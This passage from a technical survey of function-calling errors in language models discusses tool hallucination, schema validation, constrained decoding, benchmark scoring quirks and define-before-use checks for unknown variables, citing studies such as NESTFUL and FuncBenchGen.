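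Lee and colleagues had each model condense the tool descriptions into one or two clear sentences, with mixed results. On the similar tools, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 59.6% to 65.1%, but Llama3.2-3B fell from 55.0% to 45.3%. Clearer wording may not help if the tools overlap, and a shorter description can lose the detail that distinguishes one tool from another.

A third proposed cause is that the model has no suitable tool but makes a call anyway. Preventing invented names doesn't stop such calls. When Lee and colleagues used constrained decoding to restrict Qwen2.5-3B to listed names and a "None" option, its score on tasks without a suitable tool dropped from 83.6% to 60.9%.

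*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests how models respond when the tool they need is missing, with queries for 296 different tools. In the no-tool test, the application offers the model no tools, and the user asks for one by name, such as `get_restaurant_address`. In the irrelevant-tool test, the application offers one tool that can't help, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that it doesn't have the necessary tool. DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses.

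The resulting rates include much more than failed lookups, because the judge also counts direct answers and uses of the irrelevant tool as hallucinations. In one published example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it would use the restaurant tool and then gave a made-up address. The model never made a structured call, so an executor would have had no name to look up. It also didn't invent the tool's name, which the user had supplied.

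### Does reasoning training make it worse?

Yin and colleagues used this benchmark to compare models with and without extra reasoning. These are some of their hallucination rates:

| Comparison | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training to reason and use tools | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Llama3.1-8B, standard version and version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
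| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Kimi-K2, standard and thinking versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The rates rose in every comparison. They also rose when Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematical word problems, so practice with tools can't fully explain the increase.

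They also trained the same model on the same tool tasks without asking it to reason first, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of training in general. Its hallucination rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. This is the best evidence that reasoning itself contributes to hallucination, but the two trained models also differed in how much they learned. The reward on the training benchmark's validation tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.28 without reasoning and to 0.45 with it. Some of the extra hallucination could therefore come from a stronger learned tendency to use tools.

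The comparisons have other weaknesses. In the irrelevant-tool test, reasoning and non-reasoning models received different instructions, and both sets told the model to call functions. Some differences are small. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its no-tool rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is about four more responses out of 296.

Yu and colleagues found that thinking mode reduced Qwen3-8B's "Wrong Name / Missing Info" failures from 145 to 91 but increased Qwen3-4B's from 79 to 97. Because that label is loose, these counts neither confirm nor refute the effect. Yin and colleagues have shown a consistent rise in unsupported tool use among models from 2025 and earlier, but not how much of it consists of invented function names.

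Yin and colleagues suggest that reasoning training disturbs the model's internal representations of tool requests. After the mathematical training, these representations had changed more than those of mathematical problems. But after the tool training, both had changed by similar amounts, so uneven change can't be the general explanation.

They also tried two remedies on the model that had learned to reason and use tools. An instruction not to use tools "not explicitly provided" lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward for ordinary tool use also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

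### Predicting bad calls from activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, contain some information about whether a call will be wrong. Yin and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on them to separate correct from hallucinated responses. Classifiers using the later layers did best, with accuracy above 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's formula measures accuracy on the same labelled set they describe training on, so the classifiers might do worse on new responses.

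Healy and colleagues trained a small neural network for each of three open models to detect hallucinated calls. Each network took as input the model's last-layer activations at the function name, across the arguments and at the end of the call. The tasks were calculations in areas such as health and finance. A call counted as hallucinated if its name or arguments differed from the reference call.

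The accuracies sound better than they are, because most calls were correct to begin with:

| Model | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always predicting "correct" | Share of bad calls that the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% |

For Qwen-7B, the classifier was less accurate than a rule that approves every call. Asking the model the same question three times and checking whether its calls agreed was about 94% accurate for all three models. This check takes more computation than the classifier, which can use activations the model has already produced.

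Neither study tests whether activations predict invented names in particular, since both combine several kinds of mistake under one label. An executor can detect invented names exactly without such a prediction, by looking them up before it runs anything. A reliable classifier would be more useful for catching calls to functions that exist but don't suit the request, because a live application has no gold call to compare them against.

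## Wrong argument counts and other breaches of the schema

FuncBenchGen's class Wrong Number of Inputs covers only one way a call can break a function's schema. A call can also have the right number of arguments but misname one, give one the wrong type, or use a value the schema doesn't allow.

### Counting and full validation

Counting arguments is the simplest way to check them because it ignores their names and values. The executor only compares the number of arguments in the call with the number the schema allows. The schema for `search_tours` allows two or three arguments because `location_id` and `date` are required and `language` is optional.

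Full schema validation also compares names, types and allowed values. Here are five faulty calls to `search_tours`, whose schema accepts only `en`, `fr` or `de` as a language and forbids extra parameters:

| Arguments in the call | Count | Result of full validation |
|---|---|---|
| `{"location_id": "loc_4817"}` | 1, too few | `date` is missing. |
| `{"location_id": "loc_4817", "day": "2027-05-12"}` | 2, allowed | `date` is missing and `day` is unexpected. |
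| `{"location_id": "loc_4817", "date": 20270512}` | 2, allowed | `date` is a number and should be a string. |
| `{"location_id": "loc_4817", "date": "2027-05-12", "language": "it"}` | 3, allowed | `it` is not an allowed language. |
| `{"location_id": "loc_4817", "date": "2027-05-12"` | none | The closing brace is missing, so this isn't valid JSON. |

Counting the arguments detects only the missing date. A program can't count the arguments in the broken JSON because it has to parse them first.

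The model made one mistake in the call with `day`, but the validator finds two breaches and can report both. A scheme that gives each call a single label can record only one of them.

Optional parameters make the argument count an even less reliable sign of error. If a model adds an invented `max_price` to a correct call with two arguments, the total is three, which the schema allows. This can't happen in FuncBenchGen, whose functions have no optional parameters.

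Even full validation catches only the errors that the schema rules out. `search_tours` accepts any string as a date, so `"tomorrow"` passes, although the description asks for YYYY-MM-DD. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), a benchmark of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard, found map calls whose longitude and latitude were out of range. Developers write these schemas in JSON Schema, which lets them set a minimum and maximum for a number. If the schema only asks for a number, a longitude of 500 is valid.

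Rule-based checks of this kind are older than FuncBenchGen. In 2024 the Salesforce team that developed xLAM, a family of models trained to call functions, used rules to detect undefined functions, undefined arguments and wrong argument types. Those rules would catch `day` as an undefined argument, an error that counting arguments misses.

### The Berkeley checker, step by step

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores many calls without running them. It parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the function name and each argument separately, and compares the tree with a reference answer. Patil and colleagues say this method scales easily to thousands of functions.

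Llama Stack's *feat*, a code change, adds the leaderboard's tests to Meta's open-source toolkit for AI applications, including the parsing step and its two error types. *Live API-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-step calls to real APIs, used the leaderboard's error-analysis script to build its error categories for the steps after parsing. The table applies both sets of labels to the question about the loaded die, whose reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and shortens the function's name to `calc`.

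| Step | Example of a failure | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the text | `calc(n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | `decoder_failed` |
| Find a call in the parsed text | output that parses but contains no call | `decoder_wrong_output_format` |
| Count the calls | two calls where the task needs one | `wrong_func_count` |
| Look up the name | `binomial(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | `hallucinated_func_name`, or `wrong_func_name` if the function is on the list but is the wrong one |
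| Look for required parameters | `calc(n=20, k=5)` | `missing_required_parameter` |
| Look for unexpected parameters | `calc(n=20, k=5, p=0.6, sides=6)` | `unexpected_param` |
| Check types | `calc(n=20, k=5, p="0.6")` | `value_error` |
| Compare values | `calc(n=20, k=5, p=0.5)` | `value_error` |

*Live API-Bench* puts wrong types and wrong values in the same category. Like FuncBenchGen, it also gives each failure only the first label that applies. The tour search with `day` instead of `date` would therefore count as a missing required parameter, even though the model supplied the date.

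The parser also affects the labels. When a model writes its call as Python, the parser in Llama Stack keeps arguments of the form `name=value` but drops values without names. It would read `calc(20, 5, 0.6)` as a call with no arguments, which then fails because required parameters are missing. The parser also evaluates arithmetic, so `p=3/5` becomes 0.6 and passes.

Because of this, the same mistake, leaving out the quotation marks around a date, can produce different error types depending on the month. Python reads `date=2027-10-12` as a subtraction, and the parser passes on the number 2005, which has the wrong type. With `date=2027-05-12` the parse itself fails, because Python doesn't allow a number to start with a zero as in `05`.

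The leaderboard also has tests in which no function suits the request and the model should decline to call one. In the port, any output that the parser can't decode counts as declining, so a model that tries to call an unsuitable function but omits a bracket is marked correct. Fixing the model's syntax could then lower its score on these tests, even if it attempted the same calls.

### Faulty inputs and faulty parameters

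A checker can identify which rule a call broke but not why the model broke it. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tried to separate the model's own mistakes from those that poor inputs cause. They began by reading records of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and grouping the parameter failures they found. Three annotators revised the groups until their agreement, measured by a statistic that corrects for chance, was above 0.9 out of 1. They settled on five categories:

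| Category | Example from the paper | Would a schema validator reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Information | The user asks about the gender of someone named Alex from the United States, and the model leaves out the country. | only if the parameter is required |
| Redundant Information | The model limits a job search to the United States, although the user named no country. | no |
| Hallucination Name | The model passes `query` to a function whose parameter is called `q`. | yes, if the schema forbids extra parameters |
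| Task Deviation | The user asks about Australia, and the model passes `US`. | no |
| Specification Mismatch | The model passes `Australia` where the function needs an abbreviation such as `AU`. | only if the schema expresses the rule |

The `query` example is a real case of a call with the right number of arguments but a wrong argument name. In another, a user wanted page 5 of a discussion board, and the model called `get_threads` with `board` and `page_size`. The function rejected `page_size` as an unexpected argument. The model then tried two other functions and never produced the summary.

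For the main experiment, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 attempts from each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. They repeated every attempt with 15 different changes to the input and compared the new parameters with the original ones. The changes fell into three groups:

- **Tool documentation (6).** They removed the descriptions of required parameters, removed all examples, inserted descriptions from unrelated tools, changed the data types, swapped two descriptions, or reordered the descriptions.
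- **The user's request (4).** They removed the first or the last piece of parameter information, replaced the parameters with complicated phrases, or added similar but irrelevant information.
- **Tool results (5).** They replaced the field names with labels such as `Object_1`, added a prefix to identifiers, changed the field names to one of two naming styles (camel case or underscores), or damaged the JSON at its end.

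Wrong data types in the documentation had the clearest effect, leading to specification mismatches in 20.5% to 24.0% of attempts, depending on the model. No other change produced more than 7.3%. The error here lies mainly in the documentation, which the model followed. Removing information from the request led to task deviations in 41.7% to 58.8% of attempts. The models often made up the missing value instead of asking for it.

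Removing parameter descriptions raised missing information to 22.2% for ToolLLaMA-v2 and 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-Plus was much less sensitive, at 5.3%.

Hallucinated parameter names stayed between 0% and 3.7% whatever Xiong and colleagues changed. They conclude that these errors come mainly from the model and recommend remedies such as fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Their evidence for this is limited because none of the six changes to the documentation altered a parameter's name, so the experiment can't show whether bad names cause naming errors. The documentation may also matter, since Qwen2.5-Plus, the model that made the most naming errors, averaged 2.6% under the documentation changes, compared with 1.5% under the request changes and 1.8% under the result changes.

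The other rates are hard to interpret because the paper's main results don't include a second run with unchanged inputs, which would show how often a model varies its parameters anyway. When the only change was to write field names with underscores, GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated from the task in 18.8% of attempts and ToolLLaMA-v2 in 0.8%. Much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate may be ordinary variation between runs. The effects of wrong types and missing information are large enough to distinguish clearly from this variation, but many of the smaller effects aren't.

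More than half of the failed attempts had several kinds of failure. A checker that stops at the first error would miss some of these.

### Constrained decoding

A program can also prevent most schema errors while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns every possible token a probability. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema:

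1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of characters form a valid call.
2. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual.
3. The software checks which tokens could continue a valid call from the current position and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, moves to the new position in the grammar and repeats the process. The call can end only where the grammar allows it.

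Suppose the model has written `{"location_id": "loc_4817", "da` and is about to finish the name as `day`. The schema has no such parameter, so the software blocks the `y`, and the model has to continue with `date`. It then has to put the date in quotation marks, because the schema defines it as a string. It can't close the call until it has supplied a date.

Commercial providers offer this as an option. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that a function's inputs match the schema if the developer sets `strict` to true, and Anthropic's *structured outputs* extends the guarantee to function names. Without it, according to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, a model might, for example, send `"2"` instead of `2` or leave out a required field.

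OpenAI makes a similar promise for arguments, on supported models and request settings, if the schema uses only a supported subset of JSON Schema. The promise may not always hold in practice. In the forum thread *Strict mode does not enforce the JSON schema?*, one user reports that the output of OpenAI's models often violated even simple schemas when the prompt encouraged this. This is a single report about a model from 2024.

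This guarantee does not cover whether a value is correct. The grammar enforces only what the schema specifies, and `loc_4817` and `loc_4871` are both valid strings. A developer could replace the string type with a list of every real location identifier, which would stop the model from inventing one, but the model could still pick the identifier of another hotel.

Constrained decoding can turn a visible error into a hidden one. If a user asks for a tour in Italian, an unconstrained model may write `"language": "it"`, and the validator will reject the call. Under the constraint, a model that has begun the `language` field must choose `en`, `fr` or `de`, so the call is valid but the user gets tours in the wrong language. Likewise, if the user never mentioned a date, a model that has started a call to `search_tours` has to make one up.

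### What the constraint improves

Measurements from 2026 show large gains for models that often break the schema and none for models that don't. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents software for constrained decoding, includes these results on the Berkeley tests:

| Model | Valid under the schema, without → with constraint | Correct calls, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.1% → 100% | 6.1% → 32.8% |
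| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% → 100% | 33.1% → 77.8% |

With the constraint, the 3B model did better than the unconstrained Llama-3.1-70B. The 1B model's calls were all valid, but two thirds of its results were still wrong.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often the repaired calls were correct, if both rates cover the same tasks and no correct call became wrong. For the 3B model, about 75% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 81% of the calls that were valid without the constraint. For the 1B model, the figures were 34% and 28%. The constraint seems to have let each model reach roughly its usual accuracy on calls that would otherwise have been invalid. It doesn't seem to have made the models much better at choosing functions or values.

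*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this reading. Its Llama and Mistral models produced valid calls every time without constrained decoding, and adding it changed their accuracy on the Berkeley tests by 0.0 percentage points.

The errors that remain after constrained decoding are mostly about values. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies constraints to diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. The constraints repaired an invented function name, a misspelt argument name and a wrongly capitalised one. Among the remaining failures, one call used an allowed value that didn't match the reference, and another left out an optional argument that the model could have inferred from the request.

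*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) compared structural validity with correctness for 100 recorded responses to simple Python tasks. In 97, a program could recover calls that named an available function and had valid parameter names, types and values from the allowed lists. The official Berkeley checker, which is stricter, passed 92 of the 100, so at least five responses with structurally valid calls failed it.

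*Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, found a similar imbalance. Of 360 records with an argument failure, 223 scored worst on the accuracy of values, 31 on types, 16 on completeness and 11 on parameter names. These totals count each record once, so they leave out any milder faults in the same record.

### Costs of the constraint

Constrained decoding can also lead a model to call a function when it should decline, as Qwen2.5-3B apparently did in the test by Lee and colleagues. But the same restriction to listed names raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for choosing the right tool on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, largely because it eliminated format errors.

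*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) notes that a grammar determines where the output ends as well as which tokens are allowed, so a constrained model may lose the chance to explain itself before it answers. To separate these effects, the study gives a model the same prompt under three conditions: free output of up to 256 tokens, free output that stops after the first line, and constrained output on the first line. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the grammar. Without such a control, part of a drop like the one Lee and colleagues found could come from the shorter output.

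A schema for the model's final answer, such as a JSON object with certain fields, can also prevent function calls. As *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains, software that enforces the schema from the first token can block the tokens that start a function call. The model then returns a well-formed answer without having looked anything up. The software gives no warning, and finding the cause currently requires tracing its source code.

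### Did strict mode hide errors in FuncBenchGen?

In FuncBenchGen's results, wrong argument counts made up 0.0% of errors for the four OpenAI models and 0.1% to 0.9% for the other three. Maekawa and colleagues take this as a sign that models generally understand the schemas. But the `strict` setting in their sample schema may have prevented wrong counts even when a model understood a function poorly. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *openai structured outputs* in 2024 that OpenAI's strict mode requires schemas to forbid extra properties. The sample schema forbids them, which suggests that it was designed for that mode.

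The available evidence narrows down which models had the schema enforced:

- **GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.** Enforcement is likely, because the study used OpenAI's own interface and the sample schema has the form that strict mode requires. Their lack of count errors fits this but doesn't prove it.
- **Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash.** Enforcement was absent or incomplete. Both models made at least a few count errors, which full enforcement would have prevented.
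- **Qwen3.** The same reasoning applies. In addition, not all software for running open models supports the option. In a forum reply to Kevin, in *The OpenAI endpoint doesn't support function strict setting*, the answer was that vLLM, a popular program of this kind, rejected the `strict` field at the time.

Even for the OpenAI models, enforcement may not have covered every call. A user in the support thread *Strict parameter doesn't work* quotes an OpenAI warning that parallel calls might not match the schema. FuncBenchGen allows several calls per round, and Maekawa and colleagues don't report whether they turned parallel calls off. The warning dates from the introduction of strict mode and may no longer have applied when they ran their tests in 2025.

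Strict mode probably explains only a small part of the low error rate, because the Gemini and Qwen3 models made few count errors without full enforcement. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.9% is just two calls. The functions are also easy to call correctly, since every parameter is a required integer. The results don't show how these models would handle schemas with optional parameters or nested objects.

Enforcement could also have moved errors into another class. Without it, a model that knew only 527 in the task with four functions might have called `func_ruz(hane=527)` and left out `jolt`, which is a Wrong Number of Inputs error. Under enforcement, the model has to supply some integer for `jolt`, and the executor will record Value Not Yet Known instead. Running the OpenAI models again with `strict` set to false would show how often this happens.

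## Variables whose values are not yet known

An unknown-variable error occurs when a model calls a function before any earlier result or initial input has supplied a value the call needs. The call may still name a real function and match its schema exactly. These errors are the most common class in FuncBenchGen's results.

A model makes an unknown-variable error if it calls `search_tours` with `loc_4817` before it has called `find_hotel`, even if the guessed value is right. The same call would be correct after the call to `find_hotel`.

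### Forms of the error

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipped prerequisite | The model calls `search_tours` without ever calling `find_hotel`. |
| Same batch | The model issues `find_hotel` and `search_tours` in one turn. |
| Invented literal or placeholder | The model writes `location_id="HOTEL_ID"`, or makes up `loc_1001`. |
| Unassigned label | The model writes `$var_7.location_id$`, but no call has the label `$var_7`. |
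| Missing field | The model writes `$var_1.postcode$`, but the result of `find_hotel` contains no postcode. |

These forms can overlap in one call. The model may skip a prerequisite or batch calls too early, so that a value is missing, and then write an invented literal in its place.

FuncBenchGen's values are plain integers, so it can't produce those of the five forms that involve placeholder strings, labels or fields. It can produce skipped prerequisites, and Maekawa and colleagues give an example from GPT-5. The model never called `func_rgy` or `func_sqo`, two required functions, but it called the target function twice, as its fifth and ninth calls, with values from two other functions.

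A prerequisite call can also run but fail. If `find_hotel` returns "hotel not found", the location is still unknown, even though the trace contains a call to the right function. *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating training data, lists making up a substitute value after a failed call among the mistakes to prevent.

Issuing two calls in one turn is an error only if one needs the other's result. *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on parallel tool calls, has a language model judge whether one tool in a pair depends on the other. The model's instructions define a dependency as hard if a required argument can come only from the other tool's output, as an opaque identifier usually does. Two tools don't depend on each other just because both take a city from the user's request.

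The same instructions include a dependency in which a tool may need something that another tool creates or changes, even when no values are missing. For example, a user might give the number of a cancelled booking and ask to reinstate the booking and add a passenger. Adding the passenger will fail until the booking is active again, and a check for missing values alone won't detect this because the user has already supplied the booking number.

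### Checking that a value exists before its use

FuncBenchGen's dataflow availability check is a define-before-use test, a standard idea in programming. An executor that ran only this test could work as follows:

```
known = initial inputs

for each call, in order:
    missing = variables the call needs that are not in known
    if missing is not empty:
        reject the call and report what is missing
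    else:
        run the call
        add each value in its result to known
```

Suppose the user wants a tour and a taxi that leaves when the tour ends. To keep the example short, the search returns only one tour. The model writes this plan, in which each label stands for the result of a call:

```
$hotel = find_hotel(name, city)
$taxi  = book_taxi($hotel.location_id, $tour.end_time)
$tour  = search_tours($hotel.location_id, date)
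```

| Call | Variables it needs | Known before the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_hotel` | name, city | name, city, date | The call runs and adds `$hotel.location_id`. |
| `book_taxi` | `$hotel.location_id`, `$tour.end_time` | name, city, date, `$hotel.location_id` | The executor rejects the call because `$tour.end_time` is missing. |
| `search_tours` | `$hotel.location_id`, date | name, city, date, `$hotel.location_id` | The call runs and adds `$tour.end_time`. |

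If the model now repeats the taxi call, it will pass.

Python applies the same test when it runs a program:

```python
hotel = find_hotel("Hotel Lumen", "Paris")
taxi = book_taxi(hotel["location_id"], tour["end_time"])
tour = search_tours(hotel["location_id"], "2027-05-12")
```

Execution stops at the second line with `NameError: name 'tour' is not defined`. A missing field causes a different error. If `hotel` exists but has no postcode, `hotel["postcode"]` raises a `KeyError`.

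Python raises a `NameError` only when it reaches the faulty line, so the hotel lookup has already run. That does no harm here, but it would if the first line had paid for something. An executor that receives a whole plan with labels can check every label before running anything. It can also check the fields in advance if the schemas describe what each function returns.

The word "needs" in the pseudocode can mean two things. A check on labels or code covers only the variables that the model referred to, while FuncBenchGen's check starts from the variable that should fill each parameter. If the model had written `"17:00"` instead of `$tour.end_time`, the label check would have accepted the taxi call because `"17:00"` doesn't refer to a variable, but FuncBenchGen's check would still have rejected it.

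### Why copied values are harder to check

Labels reduce the check for unknown variables to a lookup. In Kovalenko and Redchych's notation, a call can refer only to earlier calls in the same turn, and the executor runs each call once its inputs are ready. Dependent calls can therefore share a turn without one using a value that another has not yet returned.

When a call contains copied literals, the executor has to search the request and the earlier results for the same strings. It can wrongly approve a value that matches by coincidence, such as a common date or a small number, or reject a legitimate value that appears nowhere in the log. If the user says "12 May 2027" and the model writes `2027-05-12`, the strings don't match. If the tour ends at 17:00 and the user wants a taxi an hour later, no earlier message contains `18:00`.

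*When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares the tool-use habits of different agents, uses a language model to judge such matches. A match counts as a real dependency if the value first became available through the earlier result and the agent couldn't have known it before. It doesn't count if the user had already given the value or if the match is a coincidence. These criteria are sensible, but the model's judgements could vary between runs, unlike the results of a fixed rule.

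Models may also know some values from training, which complicates classification. Suppose a flight search needs an airport code, and the application offers a function that looks codes up. If a model skips the lookup and writes `CDG` for Paris from memory, the search still works, but a strict define-before-use test would reject the call. The test would be right to reject a hotel's internal identifier written without a lookup, because no model could know it otherwise.

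Another option is to record where values come from. When Tian and colleagues generate a training conversation, they tag every argument with its source, such as an earlier result, an earlier user message or a value the user is giving now. Their program then checks the tag against the calls it has run. Calls in the same parallel group can't use each other's outputs. This works because the program plans the source of each value before it writes the conversation, much as FuncBenchGen does. A deployed model's calls have such tags only if the model writes them itself, for example as labels.

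Kovalenko and Redchych partly check literal values by having each tool declare what it reads and changes. Their checker can then require a model to read an order before changing it. This detects a skipped lookup but doesn't show where the order number came from. In a simulated shop, Qwen3-4B completed 88% of the tasks that involved changing a delivery address. Versions of the model trained on office tasks completed only 38% to 45% of these address changes because they didn't read the order first.

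### NESTFUL and its predecessor

Executors filled in labels before NESTFUL. In 2023, *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMCompiler, in which a model first plans all the calls and writes `$1` or `$2` wherever it needs an earlier result. A separate component replaces these labels with real values as the calls finish.

Kim and colleagues examined the failures on 113 questions that required searches followed by arithmetic. GPT-4 Turbo failed in 36 attempts, or 10.6%. Errors in the plan, such as a wrong label for a later task, caused only three of these failures. The tools caused most of the others. For example, an arithmetic tool mishandled units. The paper doesn't distinguish labels that had no value yet from labels that referred to the wrong result, so the three cases can't all count as unknown-variable errors. The questions also needed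 only short plans, and the prompts included examples of similar ones.

NESTFUL tests longer chains. Of its 1,861 tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that need an average of 5.1 calls, and 446 use general Python functions and need an average of 2.1. Basu and colleagues score each answer in five ways. To see how an unknown variable affects these scores, suppose a model solves the earlier poster problem correctly except in the third of its four calls, where it should divide half the poster's area by pi but refers to `$var_9`, a label that no call has.

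| Metric | What it measures | Score in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Function F1 | how well the function names match the reference, with penalties for missing and extra names | 1 |
| Parameter F1 | the same for parameter names | 1 |
| Partial sequence accuracy | the share of calls whose name and arguments both match | 0.75 |
| Full sequence accuracy | whether the whole sequence matches | 0 |
| Win rate | whether the calls run and produce the right answer | 0 |

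All five scores would be the same if the model had referred to `$var_0`, which has a value (the area of the whole poster), but the wrong one. NESTFUL's notation makes unassigned labels easy to detect, but its published metrics don't count them separately.

The best models in the original tests, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reached a win rate of 60% with three worked examples in the prompt. They reproduced the full reference sequence in 28% and 29% of tasks. The win rate can be higher because a different sequence may also give the right answer. Choosing suitable functions was clearly not enough to win, since Llama-3.1-8B had a function F1 of 0.63, not far below GPT-4o's 0.74, but won only 11% of tasks.

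The top models solved about 75% of tasks in which only one call used an earlier result, but performance fell sharply with two or more such links. Calls that combined two earlier results were harder than simple chains. Basu and colleagues read the outputs and found that models had trouble assigning labels, using the descriptions of output fields, and passing the right label and field to later calls. They don't report how often each problem occurred.

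Some of this trouble may come from the unfamiliar notation. Basu and colleagues also tested a method called ReAct, in which the model makes one call, reads the result and then writes the next call without labels. Win rates rose from 7% to 30% for Mixtral-8x22B and from 43% to 46% for DeepSeek-V3, but fell from 16% to 7% for Hammer2.0-7b, a small model trained for function calling. The notation can't be the only obstacle, or all three would have improved. The comparison is imperfect, though, because only the label prompts contained a worked example. The best models also sometimes did a function's work themselves instead of calling it.

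### Looped models on NESTFUL

Most language models pass each token through their layers once. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* tests whether this helps with chains of calls. The main looped models in the study are two versions of Ouro, which can run up to four loops. These are some of the NESTFUL results:

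| Model | Looped? | Function F1 | Full sequence accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, fine-tuned | yes | 0.899 | 0.131 | 0.191 |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | yes | 0.922 | 0.204 | 0.371 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on the same data | no | 0.911 | 0.093 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the same data | no | 0.458 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B, released version | no | 0.979 | 0.246 | 0.345 |

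Ouro-2.6B had a higher win rate than Qwen3-8B, a model about three times its size. But Qwen3-8B matched the full reference sequence more often, so Ouro's lead seems to come from correct answers it reached through different sequences. The fine-tuned Qwen models are weak comparisons. After the same training, Qwen3-1.7B scored zero on every metric, including function names, which looks more like a problem with the output format than with chaining calls.

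Changing only the number of loops in one model is a better test. On 500 NESTFUL tasks, the win rates of both Ouro models rose with more loops. The win rate of a Llama-3.2-1B that other researchers had converted into a looped model also rose, although that model remained much weaker. The extra loops themselves therefore help, but these results don't show that they reduce unknown-variable errors in particular.

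The printed examples give some idea of what changes. In one, the user wants to turn a list of integers into a string and then normalise the string. Ouro-1.4B produced these calls:

| Loops | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `add_and_normalize`, which isn't on the list | none |
| 2 | `string_to_list`, which isn't on the list | `normalize_string(s=$var1.result$)` |
| 3 and 4 | `integer_list_to_string` | `normalize_string(s=$var1.output_0$)` |

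With two loops, the model referred to a field called `result`, but the function it should have called returns `output_0`. NESTFUL's mathematical functions do return a field called `result`, so the model may have picked up the name from an example in the prompt. The first function also didn't exist, so it could never have produced a value for `$var1`.

A define-before-use test would catch the two-loop reference but not every mistake of this kind. With one loop, the model left out the dependent call, so there was no reference to check. In another example, the model had to find the highest power of two that divides 100 and pass the result to a second function. With two loops, it called the functions in reverse order and gave both the number 100. Both calls would pass the test because 100 is in the user's request. The researchers don't claim that their examples are representative.

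Scores on NESTFUL also depend heavily on the set-up. The released Qwen3-4B had a function F1 of 0.971 in the looped-model study. Kovalenko and Redchych measured 0.39 for a closely related version after translating NESTFUL's labels into their own notation. Their models rarely used references to link calls, even after training. They attribute this to their training tasks, which included references to identifiers and addresses but not to computed numbers.

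### Placeholder identifiers in realistic tasks

Invented identifiers also occur in tests that resemble ordinary applications. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,638 tasks in 59 simulated environments, including healthcare, finance and travel, then used a language model to analyse every failed attempt by four of the models.

Wrong arguments were mainly a problem for lightweight models. These models tended to put ordinary language into the argument or make up a generic placeholder ID instead of looking up the exact identifier. In the tour example, such a model might write "the Hotel Lumen in Paris" or `hotel_001` as the location identifier. Yang and colleagues attribute this shortcut to weak multi-step reasoning, but the failed attempts don't establish its cause.

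The most common failure in all four models was calling tools in the wrong order, often by changing data without first making the necessary lookups. Larger models therefore also skip prerequisites, even if they are less likely to write an obvious placeholder. A language model assigned these labels too, although an executor could have found many made-up identifiers by checking whether they appeared in earlier results.

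### When to look a value up and when to ask

The model can get some missing values by calling another function, but it should ask the user for others. For example, `find_hotel` can supply a missing location identifier, but no function can supply a tour date that the user never gave. FuncBenchGen covers only values that the model can fetch, and its prompt tells the model that it has all the information it needs.

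Kovalenko and Redchych tested a case in between, in which the user mentions a contact by first name and the address book contains two people with that name. The lookup returns both identifiers, but only the user knows which person is meant. The model had to ask before it changed anything, so even a correct guess counted as a failure. All ten versions of Qwen3-4B scored 0% on these tasks, although the system prompt told them to ask when required information was missing. One version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks.

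These calls would pass a define-before-use test because both identifiers came from an earlier result. The test can detect a missing value, but not a case where the model has no reason to choose one of two values over the other.

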